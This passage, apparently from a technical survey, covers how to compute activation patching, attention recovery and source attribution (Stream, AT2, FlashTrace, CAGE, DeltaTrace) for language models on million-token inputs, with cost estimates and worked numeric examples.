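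An audit of one long trajectory has no such set of similar prompts, so only the single-prompt version applies. In Gemma-2-9B, 256 patches covered one in 56 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. If each neuron at each of a million positions counted as a separate component, the same number of patches would cover one in 56 million. Most of these components would probably have no effect, so the median error would be close to zero and the shift would do little. Exact patches of the highest-scoring components would still help if a handful of them cause most of the error, as on GPT-2. At ten seconds a pass, 256 patches take about 43 minutes.

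### The backward pass at a million tokens

Besides the half-terabyte of activations counted earlier, the backward pass uses the queries, keys, values and neuron activations from the forward pass. Each layer usually has four times as many neurons as its width, so the total is eight times the width per layer and token. For the same 60-layer model with a width of 4,096, that is about 4 terabytes in total at two bytes per number.

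Checkpointing reduces memory use by saving only some of the activations and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them. The figures below are for the same model with checkpointing.

| What the software keeps | Memory | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.9 TB | 0 |
| The activation entering each layer | 0.56 TB | 1 |
| The activation entering every eighth layer | 0.19 TB | 2 |

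The last two rows include working space for the layers the software is recomputing. The second prompt's activations take another half terabyte, but they can stay on disk until the backward pass reaches their layer. The gradients need almost no storage, because the software can multiply each one by δ as soon as it is computed and keep a single number. The 60 million scores of the full sweep take about 240 megabytes at four bytes each.

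The backward pass also takes more arithmetic than the forward pass on long inputs. In *LazyFlash*, Deng, Fan and Li (2026) count two large matrix products in attention's forward pass and four in its backward pass. In their tests with Qwen3-8B, attention took 547 milliseconds in the forward pass and 1,430 in the backward pass. If the backward pass counts as two pass-equivalents, attribution patching with one extra forward pass for checkpointing takes five pass-equivalents, or less than a minute at ten seconds each. GradDrop would add 60 to 120 pass-equivalents, plus further recomputation if the model doesn't fit in memory.

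LazyFlash speeds up the backward pass by skipping parts of it, while leaving the forward pass exact. It divides the sequence into blocks and measures the gradient reaching each block's attention output, which shows how much the block could contribute to the rest of the calculation. It nearly always keeps blocks with large gradients and keeps those with small gradients at random, with probability proportional to gradient size. If a block has a one-in-ten chance of being kept, LazyFlash multiplies its contribution by ten when it keeps it, so the result is correct on average. Deng and colleagues report attention backward passes up to 5.7 times faster, and 2.8 times faster in the Qwen3-8B test, with no loss of quality in the fine-tuned model.

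Attribution could benefit even more, because the metric usually depends on the output at one position. In the last layer, the gradient at every other position is exactly zero, so the software can skip those blocks without error. In earlier layers, the gradient spreads to all the positions that later ones attended to, and skipping becomes an approximation. Training averages out the resulting noise over many steps, but an attribution normally uses a single backward pass. A source could lose part of its score because the software skipped a block, or get an inflated score because a rarely kept block counted several times over. Repeating the backward pass with new random choices would show how much the scores vary, but each repeat would use up some of the time saved.

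## Attention code that does not store the attention matrix

Basic attribution patching uses activations and gradients, which software can supply at any length the model can run. The correction for saturated keys and queries also needs attention weights, as does any analysis of which earlier tokens a head attends to. On long inputs, the model computes attention with a fused attention kernel, a single GPU routine that takes queries, keys and values and returns the output, computing the attention weights along the way but not storing them.

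### How FlashAttention works

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is designed to speed up attention by moving less data between a GPU's main memory and its on-chip memory. The Nvidia A100 used in the paper has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which delivers up to 2 TB a second. Each of its 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times faster. Standard attention code writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights, and reads them again to combine the values. FlashAttention splits the table into tiles that fit in on-chip memory, then computes one tile, uses it and overwrites it with the next.

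The softmax turns a row of scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over the row. That sum isn't available until the kernel has processed the last tile, so for each query the kernel keeps the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials and the weighted sum of the values. It subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials to keep the numbers small, and rescales both sums whenever a later tile has a larger score.

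In a small example, a row of four tokens is split into two tiles. The first tile has scores 2 and 0 and values 10 and 20, and the second has scores 3 and 1 and values 30 and 40.

| | Largest score | Sum of exponentials | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tile | 2 | 1.135 | 12.71 |
| First tile, rescaled by e⁻¹ | 3 | 0.418 | 4.67 |
| Second tile alone | 3 | 1.135 | 35.41 |
| Both | 3 | 1.553 | 40.09 |

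The output is 40.09 / 1.553 = 25.8, the same as applying softmax to the whole row at once. The backward pass needs the weights again, so the kernel saves the largest score and the sum for each row and uses them to recompute the tiles.

Recomputing the attention matrix takes extra arithmetic but still saves time. Dao and colleagues measured a forward and backward pass through GPT-2 medium on 1,024 tokens. The number of operations rose from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion, but traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

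At a million tokens, the two numbers saved per query take 8 MB per head, compared with 2 TB for the attention pattern. The arithmetic is still quadratic, since the kernel computes half a trillion scores per head and discards each one. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that main memory traffic also remains quadratic, though with a far smaller constant.

Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) replace the running maximum with a fixed number on Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs and save the reciprocal of each row's sum for the backward pass (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*).

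### What an analyst loses

PyTorch offers fused attention kernels through one function, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*. Its documentation lists a single return value, the attention output. The calling code supplies the queries, keys and values, so an analyst can save or replace them. Patching an activation, a query or a head's output therefore works as before, and so does basic attribution patching.

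The fused attention kernel does not return the attention weights. PyTorch's older attention module returns them by default, and according to a reply in the forum thread *Causal masking hint*, it uses the fused kernel only if the caller turns off this default. An analysis tool that requests the weights therefore falls back on the slower code, which runs out of memory on a long input.

Editing the weights also becomes harder. Adding −∞ to the attention score between two tokens cuts the link between them. Adding ln(1 − w) instead multiplies the unnormalised weight by 1 − w, which is how Liaw and colleagues partially remove links in their sketching method. PyTorch's function accepts a mask of these values but raises an error if the mask is combined with built-in causal masking, so the mask must also encode the causal rule for every pair of tokens. Even at one byte per pair, that takes 1 TB for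 a million tokens.

PyTorch's FlexAttention is another fused kernel that avoids the large mask. The analyst writes a small function that takes a score, its head and its two positions and returns a new score (PyTorch, *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention*, 2024). The kernel applies this function inside each tile. FlexAttention used to run at about 60% of the speed of the best fused kernel on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, but a new version is 1.2 to 3.2 times faster than the old one, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*.

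The new version has two drawbacks for attribution:

- Any number written into the editing function becomes part of the compiled kernel. A sweep that edits a different position each time would recompile the kernel for every edit, unless the function reads the position from a tensor.
- It cannot compute gradients with respect to numbers that the function reads from memory, such as one removal weight per source. For those, the analyst needs the older and slower version.

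The standard kernel also lacks second derivatives. In the forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user reports getting an error when computing Hessian-vector products for a GPT model, because PyTorch had no derivative for the kernel's backward pass. Morehead's *jvp flash attention* provides a separate kernel with second derivatives. PyTorch's plain implementation, the math backend, is another option, but it builds the whole attention matrix.

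PyTorch warns that outputs can vary with the choice of kernel, so both runs in a patching experiment should use the same one. Attention weights that an analyst recomputes may also differ from those the model used. For example, *MpFA* (2026) describes kernels with 4-bit queries and keys, and recomputing the weights from 16-bit copies would not reproduce their rounding. An analyst can check a recomputed row by multiplying it by the saved values and comparing the result with the head's actual output.

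### Getting the weights back

Most questions about a head concern only a few rows of its attention matrix. If a model answers "3 May", the rows for those tokens show where each head attended while producing the date. An analyst can compute these rows by multiplying the queries at those positions by all the earlier keys, which the KV cache already holds, and applying the softmax. For 100 query positions over a million tokens, the rows take 200 MB per head. Memory isn't a problem because the heads can be processed one at a time, and the arithmetic is about a ten-thousandth of the attention arithmetic in a full pass.

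Attention rows show only one step of reading. In the port-number example, the rows for the agent's final answer may point only to its summary. Tracing the answer back to the configuration file also requires the rows for the summary's tokens, and then the rows for the tokens of the earlier copies.

The opposite question is which later tokens read a given sentence, and this needs columns of the pattern. A column is expensive to rebuild from nothing, because each of its entries belongs to a different row and needs that row's sum. FlexAttention can return the logarithm of each row's sum of exponentials, called the log-sum-exp, which takes 4 MB per head for a million tokens. Any single weight then takes one multiplication of a query by a key:

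weight of token j for query i = exp(scoreᵢⱼ − log-sum-expᵢ)

In the four-token example, the log-sum-exp is 3.44, so the third token's weight is e^(3 − 3.44) = 0.64. An analyst who saved the log-sum-exp for every row can compute a full column with a million such calculations.

Some analyses need the entire pattern, or at least a summary of it. They can rebuild it tile by tile, as the kernel does, and discard each tile after taking what they need. For instance, averaging the weights over blocks of 32 by 32 tokens shrinks a head's pattern from 2 TB to 2 GB. DeltaTrace also rebuilds and discards tiles in its backward pass.

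Finally, the analyst can shorten the input until the plain kernel fits in memory. PyTorch's math backend stores intermediate results at 32 bits, so a 20,000-token input needs at least 1.6 GB per head, or 51 GB for a layer of 32 heads. The weights then describe the model's attention over the shortened text.

The table gives the requirements for one head. The last column compares the arithmetic with that of the head's attention in one forward pass over a million tokens.

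| Method | Memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rows | 200 MB | 0.01% |
| One column, with the log-sum-exp saved | 6 MB | 0.0001% |
| Averages over blocks of 32 by 32 tokens | 2 GB | about 50% |
| Plain kernel on 20,000 tokens | 1.6 GB | under 0.1% |
| Full pattern | 2 TB | about 50% |

*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on contexts of up to a million tokens in which each query attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens. The model's fused kernel never builds a table of the selected pairs or computes the weights that full attention would give. Zan, Zhang and colleagues recomputed both with a slower implementation, on a single sample of about 6,000 tokens. The selected tokens included only 56% to 66% of the 2,048 that full attention weighted most heavily, but they held 95% to 98% of its total weight. This sample is an easy case because 2,048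 tokens are about a third of it, whereas they would be only 0.2% of a million-token input.

With sparse attention, attribution patching can also miss the effect of a patch large enough to make the model select a token it had not selected before. A small change to an unselected token usually leaves it unselected, so the gradient through that attention link is zero.

### Collecting activations from an inference server

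Companies run large models on inference servers, programs that handle many requests at once and rearrange the inputs for speed. Two open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, now have built-in support for returning hidden states, the activations between layers. The option is off by default in SGLang. According to the vLLM project, earlier approaches patched the server's code and had to turn off features such as automatic batching and the reuse of cached prefixes. Prefix caching interferes with collecting activations because a server that loads a cached prefix does not recompute its activations, so there are none to save.

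Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified the SGLang server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Two of the server's optimisations, chunked prefill and continuous batching, made it hard to tell which token an activation belonged to. With chunked prefill, the model reads a long prompt in chunks, with one run for each chunk. SGLang's *Server Arguments* recommends smaller chunks when long prompts run out of memory and gives 4,096 tokens as an example. At that size, a million-token prompt takes 245 runs. With continuous batching, the server joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long sequence.

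Suppose an analyst wants to patch position 700,000 of a trajectory that is processed in chunks of 4,096 tokens. That position is in the 171st chunk, at offset 3,680. If the server has put 1,500 tokens from another request in front of that chunk, the activation is at offset 5,180, and a patch at offset 3,680 would change the wrong token.

Goodfire's software records the sequence, token offset and chunk with each batch of activations. It copies the activations to a spare area of GPU memory. Separate threads then move them to the CPU, sort them by document and write them to disk while the model keeps running. The model's weights are spread over eight GPUs, and each GPU computes only part of a layer's result, so Goodfire reads each activation after the server has combined the parts.

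Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could collect 3 billion activations from one layer in six hours. After compression, these activations took up 33 TB, or 11 GB per million tokens. Goodfire collected no attention weights, but the activations entering a layer are enough to recompute its queries and keys, which can then be used to compute any row of its attention pattern.

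Goodfire had the model write its responses, then ran the finished texts through prefill, which is much faster than generating token by token. An auditor with a finished trajectory can also run it through prefill. Goodfire also built steering on this system, changing activations while the model reasons. Activation patching also requires changing activations during a run.

### Pruning attention links with Stream

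Stream, the method by Rosser and colleagues, looks for the small part of each attention pattern that matters and never builds the rest. They published it in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It adapts an existing algorithm for fast attention, HiP, and searches each head as follows:

1. Divide the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens, which is about a sentence.
2. For one block of queries, split the text into k equal stretches.
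3. Cut each stretch in half. Score each half by its first block, using the largest product of any query in the query block with any key in that first block.
4. Keep the k highest-scoring halves and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each stretch is a single block, then move on to the next block of queries.

A million tokens make 31,250 blocks. With k = 8, the search starts from eight stretches of about 3,900 blocks each and scores 16 halves in each of about 12 rounds. That is about 190 comparisons per query block, instead of up to 31,250. For fixed k, total time grows in proportion to T log T and memory in proportion to T.

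Step 3 is the weak point. In the first round, it keeps or drops a stretch of nearly 2,000 blocks based on the score of its first 32-token block. An important sentence in the middle of the stretch is dropped unless that first block also scores well, so the search relies on nearby blocks having similar scores.

To choose k, Rosser and colleagues run the model with only the selected links and check whether it still produces the first two tokens of its original output. A binary search finds the smallest k that passes. At a million tokens this takes about 15 trials. They report that each trial takes less time than two ordinary passes, so the whole search should take less time than about 30. In their tests, a k large enough to reproduce two tokens usually reproduced the whole output. They left the first three layers unpruned because attention is denser there.

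The first test of Stream used reasoning by a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on maths problems. On texts of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links, and the blocks that drew the most attention in the full pattern remained visible. These blocks may be "thought anchors", steps with an outsized influence on later reasoning. The pruned pattern took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full one, largely because it stores one number for each pair of blocks instead of about a thousand attention weights.

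The second test used Gemma 3 1B, which had to retrieve a fact hidden in up to 20,000 tokens of other text. Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links and kept the path to the fact. In a 1,000-token example, retrieval worked with k = 6 and failed with k = 3. The links that made the difference, those kept at k = 6 but not at k = 3, ran from the hidden fact to the output by two routes, one through the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks.

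Both tests used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 20,000 tokens or fewer. If Stream still had to keep 4% of the links at a million tokens, each query block would be linked to about 1,250 key blocks, too many for a person to read.

Retrieval also failed above 8,000 tokens at some pruning settings, mainly for facts near the end of the text. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the fixed k, which covers most of the earlier blocks for a query near the start but only a tiny fraction of them for a query near the end. They suggest letting k vary. It is unclear how severe the pruning was in those failures, because the paper says that a higher setting prunes more, but in its formula a higher setting increases k, which prunes less.

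Passing the two-token test shows that the surviving links are sufficient to start the same output, but the discarded links may still have influenced it. If ten blocks contain the same fact, a small k can keep one and drop the other nine. The test is also easy to pass when an output has a predictable beginning, as an agent's tool calls often do. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for the method, and they leave out the neurons, which do much of a model's computation. They also found that different heads stood out at different lengths.

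### Training a model to use fewer links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of the analysis. They give every pair of tokens a gate that is either open or closed. The better a query matches a key, the more likely the gate is to open, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. They then continue training an existing model to

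minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ a target

The target loss is slightly above the original model's loss. The training procedure pushes harder to close gates when the loss is below the target and eases off when it is above.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
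| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

The sparse models were much easier to analyse with activation patching. Draye and colleagues ranked heads and links by their patching effects and counted how many were needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. When copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. A finer-grained analysis of how features inside the model influence one another took several minutes instead of several hours, because closed links contribute exactly zero and the software can skip them.

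The sparse model works differently from the original, which is a drawback for auditing. On two standard tasks, the most important heads in the two GPT-2 models overlapped by only 40% to 50%. For individual links the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expect this because they aim to reorganise the computation into something simpler. An explanation drawn from the sparse model may therefore not hold for the original, so a developer who wants to rely on such explanations would have to deploy the sparse model itself.

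Even if the percentage of open links stays fixed, their number grows with the square of the input length. With 0.4% of links open, a head reading a million tokens would have about 2 billion open links, or an average of 2,000 per query. Training on longer sequences might reduce the percentage, but there is little evidence either way so far.

Draye and colleagues ran one test with a longer context, using Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links. On two retrieval tasks, it did about as well as a dense version given the same extra training, scoring 0.919 against 0.918 and 0.922 against 0.925. They call this result preliminary and describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

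## Tracing a long answer back through the model's own reasoning

An attention row shows which tokens a head attended to while the model wrote one token. When a model reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers, the rows for the answer tokens put most of their weight on the reasoning. Gradients and leave-one-out have the same problem, because the reasoning usually restates the parts of the input that the answer depends on.

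### Reasoning tokens absorb the attribution

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text, sometimes answering at once and sometimes reasoning first. They attributed the answer with AttnLRP, which passes an output's score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs at each step. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to more than 90%. Recovery, the share of the true evidence that appears in the top 10% of the ranking, fell from 26% for direct answers to less than 10% with reasoning. Recovery counts only input tokens, so the drop means that reasoning also made the ranking of those tokens less accurate.

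The exact percentages come from a single example, but the mechanism is general. Suppose one document says that the bridge opened the day after the regatta, and a second says that the regatta was on 2 May. The model reasons "so the bridge opened on 3 May" and then answers. An attribution method might assign 90% of the credit for the answer to that reasoning sentence and 10% to the first document. If the analyst discards the reasoning's share and rescales the rest, the first document gets all the credit and the second gets none, even though the date came from it.

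Attribution that stops at the model's reasoning misses the documents behind that reasoning. Tracing the reasoning back as well corrects this. Suppose an answer draws 10% directly on a document about a bridge and 90% on a reasoning sentence, which in turn drew 40% on the bridge document and 60% on a document about a regatta. The bridge document's share of the answer is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the regatta document's share is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

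Attributing a long answer takes a lot of computation. Most attribution methods explain one output token at a time, so explaining a span of M tokens takes M rounds, each covering the whole context. Pan and colleagues report that integrated gradients can take over ten hours to explain one 5,000-token response.

### One learned coefficient per attention head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid the M rounds by reading attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable, because many heads attend to text that has little influence on the answer. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ:

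score of source i = Σ θₕ × (head h's attention to source i, averaged over the response tokens), summed over all heads

Suppose one head gives source A a weight of 0.30 and source B 0.05, while another, which attends mostly to punctuation, gives them 0.05 and 0.40. A plain average ranks B first, at 0.225 against 0.175. Multiplying the first head's weights by 1.0 and the second's by 0.1, then adding them, ranks A first, at 0.305 against 0.09.

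AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each one, mask a random half of the sources, run the model and record the probability of the original response as a logit. Repeat this 32 times.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as closely as possible with the recorded logits.

Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. AT2 learns one coefficient per attention head, so 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes for every response, so AT2 needs fewer passes in total after about 2,000 responses.

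Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model for each response using many ablations, and more accurate than averaged attention or gradients. Coefficients learned from a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. On an A100 GPU, AT2 took less than half the time of a forward pass, even though it had to recompute the attention weights that FlashAttention discards.

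AT2 has also been applied to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scoring the sentences of the model's reasoning as well as the context. The scores show which reasoning steps the answer relied on, but not which parts of the input produced those steps, so absorption remains. An analyst could apply AT2 again to the highest-scoring reasoning sentences, which would take only a few more attention rows, but these experiments stop after one step.

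Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that attention weights do not capture interactions between sources, so AT2 cannot show that either of two copies of a fact would have been enough. The weights also reflect tokens the model considered but did not write. If the model gave "3 May" a probability of 0.5 and "12 March" 0.4, its heads would probably attend to the evidence for both dates. AT2 could then credit the press release that contradicts the answer.

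### Summing over the span before the costly step

FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, explains a whole span of output tokens at once and then repeats the process on the reasoning. It builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), which measures how much of each internal vector came from each source.

An attention head copies a vector vⱼ from source token j to target token i, scaled by the attention weight αᵢⱼ. Only the weight depends on the target. The head's total contribution from token j to a span S is therefore

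contribution of j to S = vⱼ × Σ αᵢⱼ, summed over the tokens i in S

If three answer tokens attend to a source with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the software adds the weights to get 0.6 and scales the source's vector vⱼ once, instead of scaling it three times and adding the results. If vⱼ = (2, −1), the contribution is (1.2, −0.6).

FlashTrace then scores the contribution by how much the sum of the vectors at the target positions would shrink without it. The size of a vector is the sum of its entries' absolute values. If the summed vector is (3, 1), its size is 4. Without the contribution it is (1.8, 1.6), with a size of 3.4, so the score is 0.6. If removing a contribution makes the sum larger, the score is zero, so FlashTrace cannot identify sources that opposed the output. Contributions to different target tokens can also cancel out before the score is computed.

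Pan and colleagues describe the cost as O(N) in the context length N. This counts operations on long vectors, which the software now performs once per source token. It still has to add up the attention weights for every pair of a source and a target. With vectors of length D, the full count for each layer is

N × (M + D) instead of N × M × D

For a span of 5,000 tokens and a D of 4,096, the formula gives a reduction of about 2,250 times. With an input of only 100 tokens, the measured time fell from over 38 minutes with IFR to under 20 seconds, a speedup of more than 130 times.

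Pan and colleagues call the M term negligible, which is reasonable when M is a few thousand. In a million-token trajectory with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, M is 96% of M + D. The software would also have to recompute the 100,000 rows of attention weights, but that takes about a tenth of the attention arithmetic in one forward pass.

In a test on a 2,048-token context with Qwen3-4B, recomputing the weights layer by layer reduced peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and took 42% longer.

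### Repeating from the important reasoning tokens

To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace runs again with the reasoning as the target span, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the previous run. Let ρ be the share of the attribution that landed on the reasoning. The final scores for the input tokens are

input scores from the answer + ρ × (input scores from the reasoning)

In the bridge example, ρ is 0.9 and the formula again gives 0.46 and 0.54. Further hops add terms, each scaled by the shares that passed through the reasoning in all the earlier runs.

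Pan and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full version that traces every reasoning token separately. On MoreHopQA, whose questions require several facts and some arithmetic, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and the full version took 11.2 seconds. The shortcut scored slightly worse on both deletion curves, RISE (0.128 versus 0.116) and MAS (0.205 versus 0.193).

The evidence that recursion helps is much weaker. On the same dataset, RISE was 0.127 with no recursion and 0.128, 0.130 and 0.133 with one, two and three hops, while MAS stayed between 0.205 and 0.209. These figures don't support the paper's description of the first hop as a significant improvement. IFR scored 0.146 on RISE and 0.228 on MAS, so nearly all of FlashTrace's lead over it came from scoring the span as a whole. The first hop moved attribution from the reasoning to the input, but the ranking of the input tokens barely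 improved.

Choosing which part of the output to attribute matters more. On HotpotQA, attributing only the last token of the response reduced recovery from 38% to 16%. On 133 Python exercises, FlashTrace scored 0.013 on RISE when attributing the whole block of generated code, while IFR scored 0.71 when attributing only the last line.

Pan and colleagues list two ways FlashTrace can fail. When the evidence is spread over many tokens that each contribute a little, the scores are spread thinly, and important tokens can fall out of the top 10%. Formatting and connecting words can also get scores that are too high. In such cases, they recommend treating the output as a rough localisation.

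### A graph over sentences

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the reasoning without merging it into one span. Their framework, CAGE, treats each sentence as a node and uses an existing attribution method to score how much every earlier sentence influenced each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. If A is the table of these direct influences and I the identity matrix, the total influence along all paths is

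Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A² covers paths with one sentence in between, A³ covers paths with two, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs forwards.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution using five underlying methods and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE scored better in all 80 deletion tests in their main results. On MoreHopQA with Qwen3-8B and leave-one-out as the underlying method, CAGE lowered RISE from 0.305 to 0.230. This is a much larger gain than recursion gave FlashTrace, perhaps because the direct scores were worse to begin with.

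On maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, CAGE also spread its scores more evenly over the sentences that mattered in 17 of 20 comparisons. Its rescaling loses information about opposing sources, but Walker and Ewetz found that faithfulness dropped substantially when they relaxed the rescaling. Signed influences multiplied along a long chain can change sign repeatedly and cancel out.

The graph needs a row of scores for every generated sentence. Leave-one-out takes at least one model run per sentence, or 40,000 runs for a million tokens at 25 tokens per sentence. The prompts in these tests were mostly a few sentences long.

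### Secant slopes

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids absorption in a different way. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original input and once with every source token replaced by an end-of-text marker, and divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the source tokens. The reasoning tokens can't absorb any of this difference because they are the same in both runs, which makes their scores exactly zero.

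Where a gradient gives the slope at one point of a curve, a secant slope is the slope of the straight line between two points on it. For an operation that turns a into h,

secant slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

where 1 marks the original run and 0 the masked run. Multiplying this slope by the change in a gives the exact change in h, however sharply the curve bends. DeltaTrace works backwards through the model as ordinary gradient code does, but uses secant slopes at every step.

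Multiplication needs a rule of its own, because both factors can change. In attention, the output is a weight p times a value v, and masking the input changes both. Writing Δ for the original minus the masked run,

Δ(pv) = p₁v₁ − p₀v₀ = p₀Δv + v₀Δp + ΔpΔv

The last term belongs to both factors. DeltaTrace gives half of it to each:

Δ(pv) = (p₀ + ½Δp)Δv + (v₀ + ½Δv)Δp = p̄Δv + v̄Δp

Here p̄ and v̄ are the averages over the two runs. As an example, take these numbers:

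| | Masked run | Original run | Change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight p | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Value v | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Product pv | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | |

The value's share is 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 and the weight's share is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, which add up to the true change of 1.7. Gradients from the original run would give 0.6 × 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7, and gradients from the masked run would give 0.1 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7.

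Now suppose that only this product changes the log-probability of the response, which rises from −6.5 to −0.5. The secant slope from the product to the log-probability is 6.0 / 1.7 = 3.53, so the value receives 0.7 × 3.53 = 2.5 and the weight receives 1.0 × 3.53 = 3.5. The software then passes each share back to whatever produced the value and the weight.

The softmax also needs its own rule, since raising one token's weight lowers all the others. For each token, DeltaTrace computes the logarithmic mean of its weights in the two runs:

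ℓ = (p₁ − p₀) / (ln p₁ − ln p₀)

The change in a token's weight is then exactly ℓ times the difference between its score change and the ℓ-weighted average score change in the row. This removes the saturation error of ordinary gradients. In the earlier example of one token among a million, raising the token's score by 13.8 lifts its weight from 0.000001 to 0.5. The token's ℓ is 0.038 and the row's weighted average change is 0.69, so the rule gives the correct rise of 0.038 × (13.8 − 0.69) = 0.50.

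### What the scores add up to

Each rule divides the change in an operation's output among its inputs without losing any of it. The backward pass starts with the whole change in log-probability, so the scores of all source tokens must add up to that change. The scores are signed, so an opposing source gets a negative score.

This guarantee fixes only the total, and many other divisions would have the same total. For example, giving the whole shared term to the weight would change the shares in the table to 0.2 and 1.5. The equal split is a reasonable convention.

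The total is also the effect of masking every source at once. A paragraph's summed scores are its share of the total, which can differ greatly from the effect of deleting the paragraph. As with Shapley values, two copies of a fact might each receive about half of their joint effect. This is more useful for finding evidence than the two scores near zero that deleting each copy separately could give.

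In most tests, Liang and colleagues score the full response, because if they scored only the answer, the fixed reasoning would supply the answer's facts in both runs. The scores then reflect everything that shaped the reasoning, including dead ends and wording that did not affect the answer. This makes the scores less useful to an auditor who wants to explain one action at the end of a long run.

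### Linear attention

Some newer models mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which doesn't compare every pair of tokens. Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, keeps a fixed-size memory that each token updates. One gate controls how much of the old memory remains, another controls how strongly the token writes its value, and a query reads the result. These layers have no attention pattern for AT2 to use.

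DeltaTrace handles Gated DeltaNet by following each token's contribution back through the later memory updates. Several factors change together at each update, so it calculates the slopes twice, with opposite pairings of the runs, and averages the results. In the example above, pairing the original weight with the masked value gives shares of 1.2 for the value and 0.5 for the weight. The reverse pairing gives 0.2 and 1.5. Each pair of shares adds up to 1.7, and averaging the two pairs gives the 0.7 and 1.0 found earlier.

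The software processes linear attention in chunks of 64 tokens, so here too the working memory grows in proportion to the input length.

### Results on 1,243 examples

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the examples that Pan and colleagues had released with FlashTrace. Of the 1,243 examples, 1,000 are synthetic tests of retrieval and variable tracking, 100 are maths problems, 95 come from MoreHopQA and 48 from HotpotQA. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. The table compares it with FlashTrace on some of these tasks.

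| Task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 2 keys | 46.3% | 67.2% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Retrieve 8 keys | 7.7% | 13.6% | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Retrieve 8 values of one key | 19.5% | 25.2% | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Follow a 10-step variable chain | 83.4% | 90.5% | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| HotpotQA | 75.0% | 85.4% | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | | | 0.349 | 0.232 |
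| MoreHopQA | | | 0.128 | 0.070 |

Recall is measured over the top 10% of tokens for the retrieval tasks and the top 30% for the variable chain and HotpotQA. For HotpotQA, recall is the share of questions where a method found every supporting fact. AttnLRP did so for 42 of the 48 questions and DeltaTrace for 41.

Both methods did badly when the model had to retrieve eight keys, partly because the token budget was too small to hold all the key sentences. The retrieval inputs have about 1,024 tokens, so the budget is about 100. If each key sentence takes 17 tokens, the eight take 136, and even a perfect ranking would recover only about 75%. Actual recovery was still well below that, and DeltaTrace's deletion scores were also worse than FlashTrace's on this task.

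The deletion tests may favour DeltaTrace because their curves end with every source token replaced by the end-of-text marker, the same comparison DeltaTrace uses to compute its scores. Recall on planted evidence doesn't have this problem, and DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on all ten synthetic tasks.

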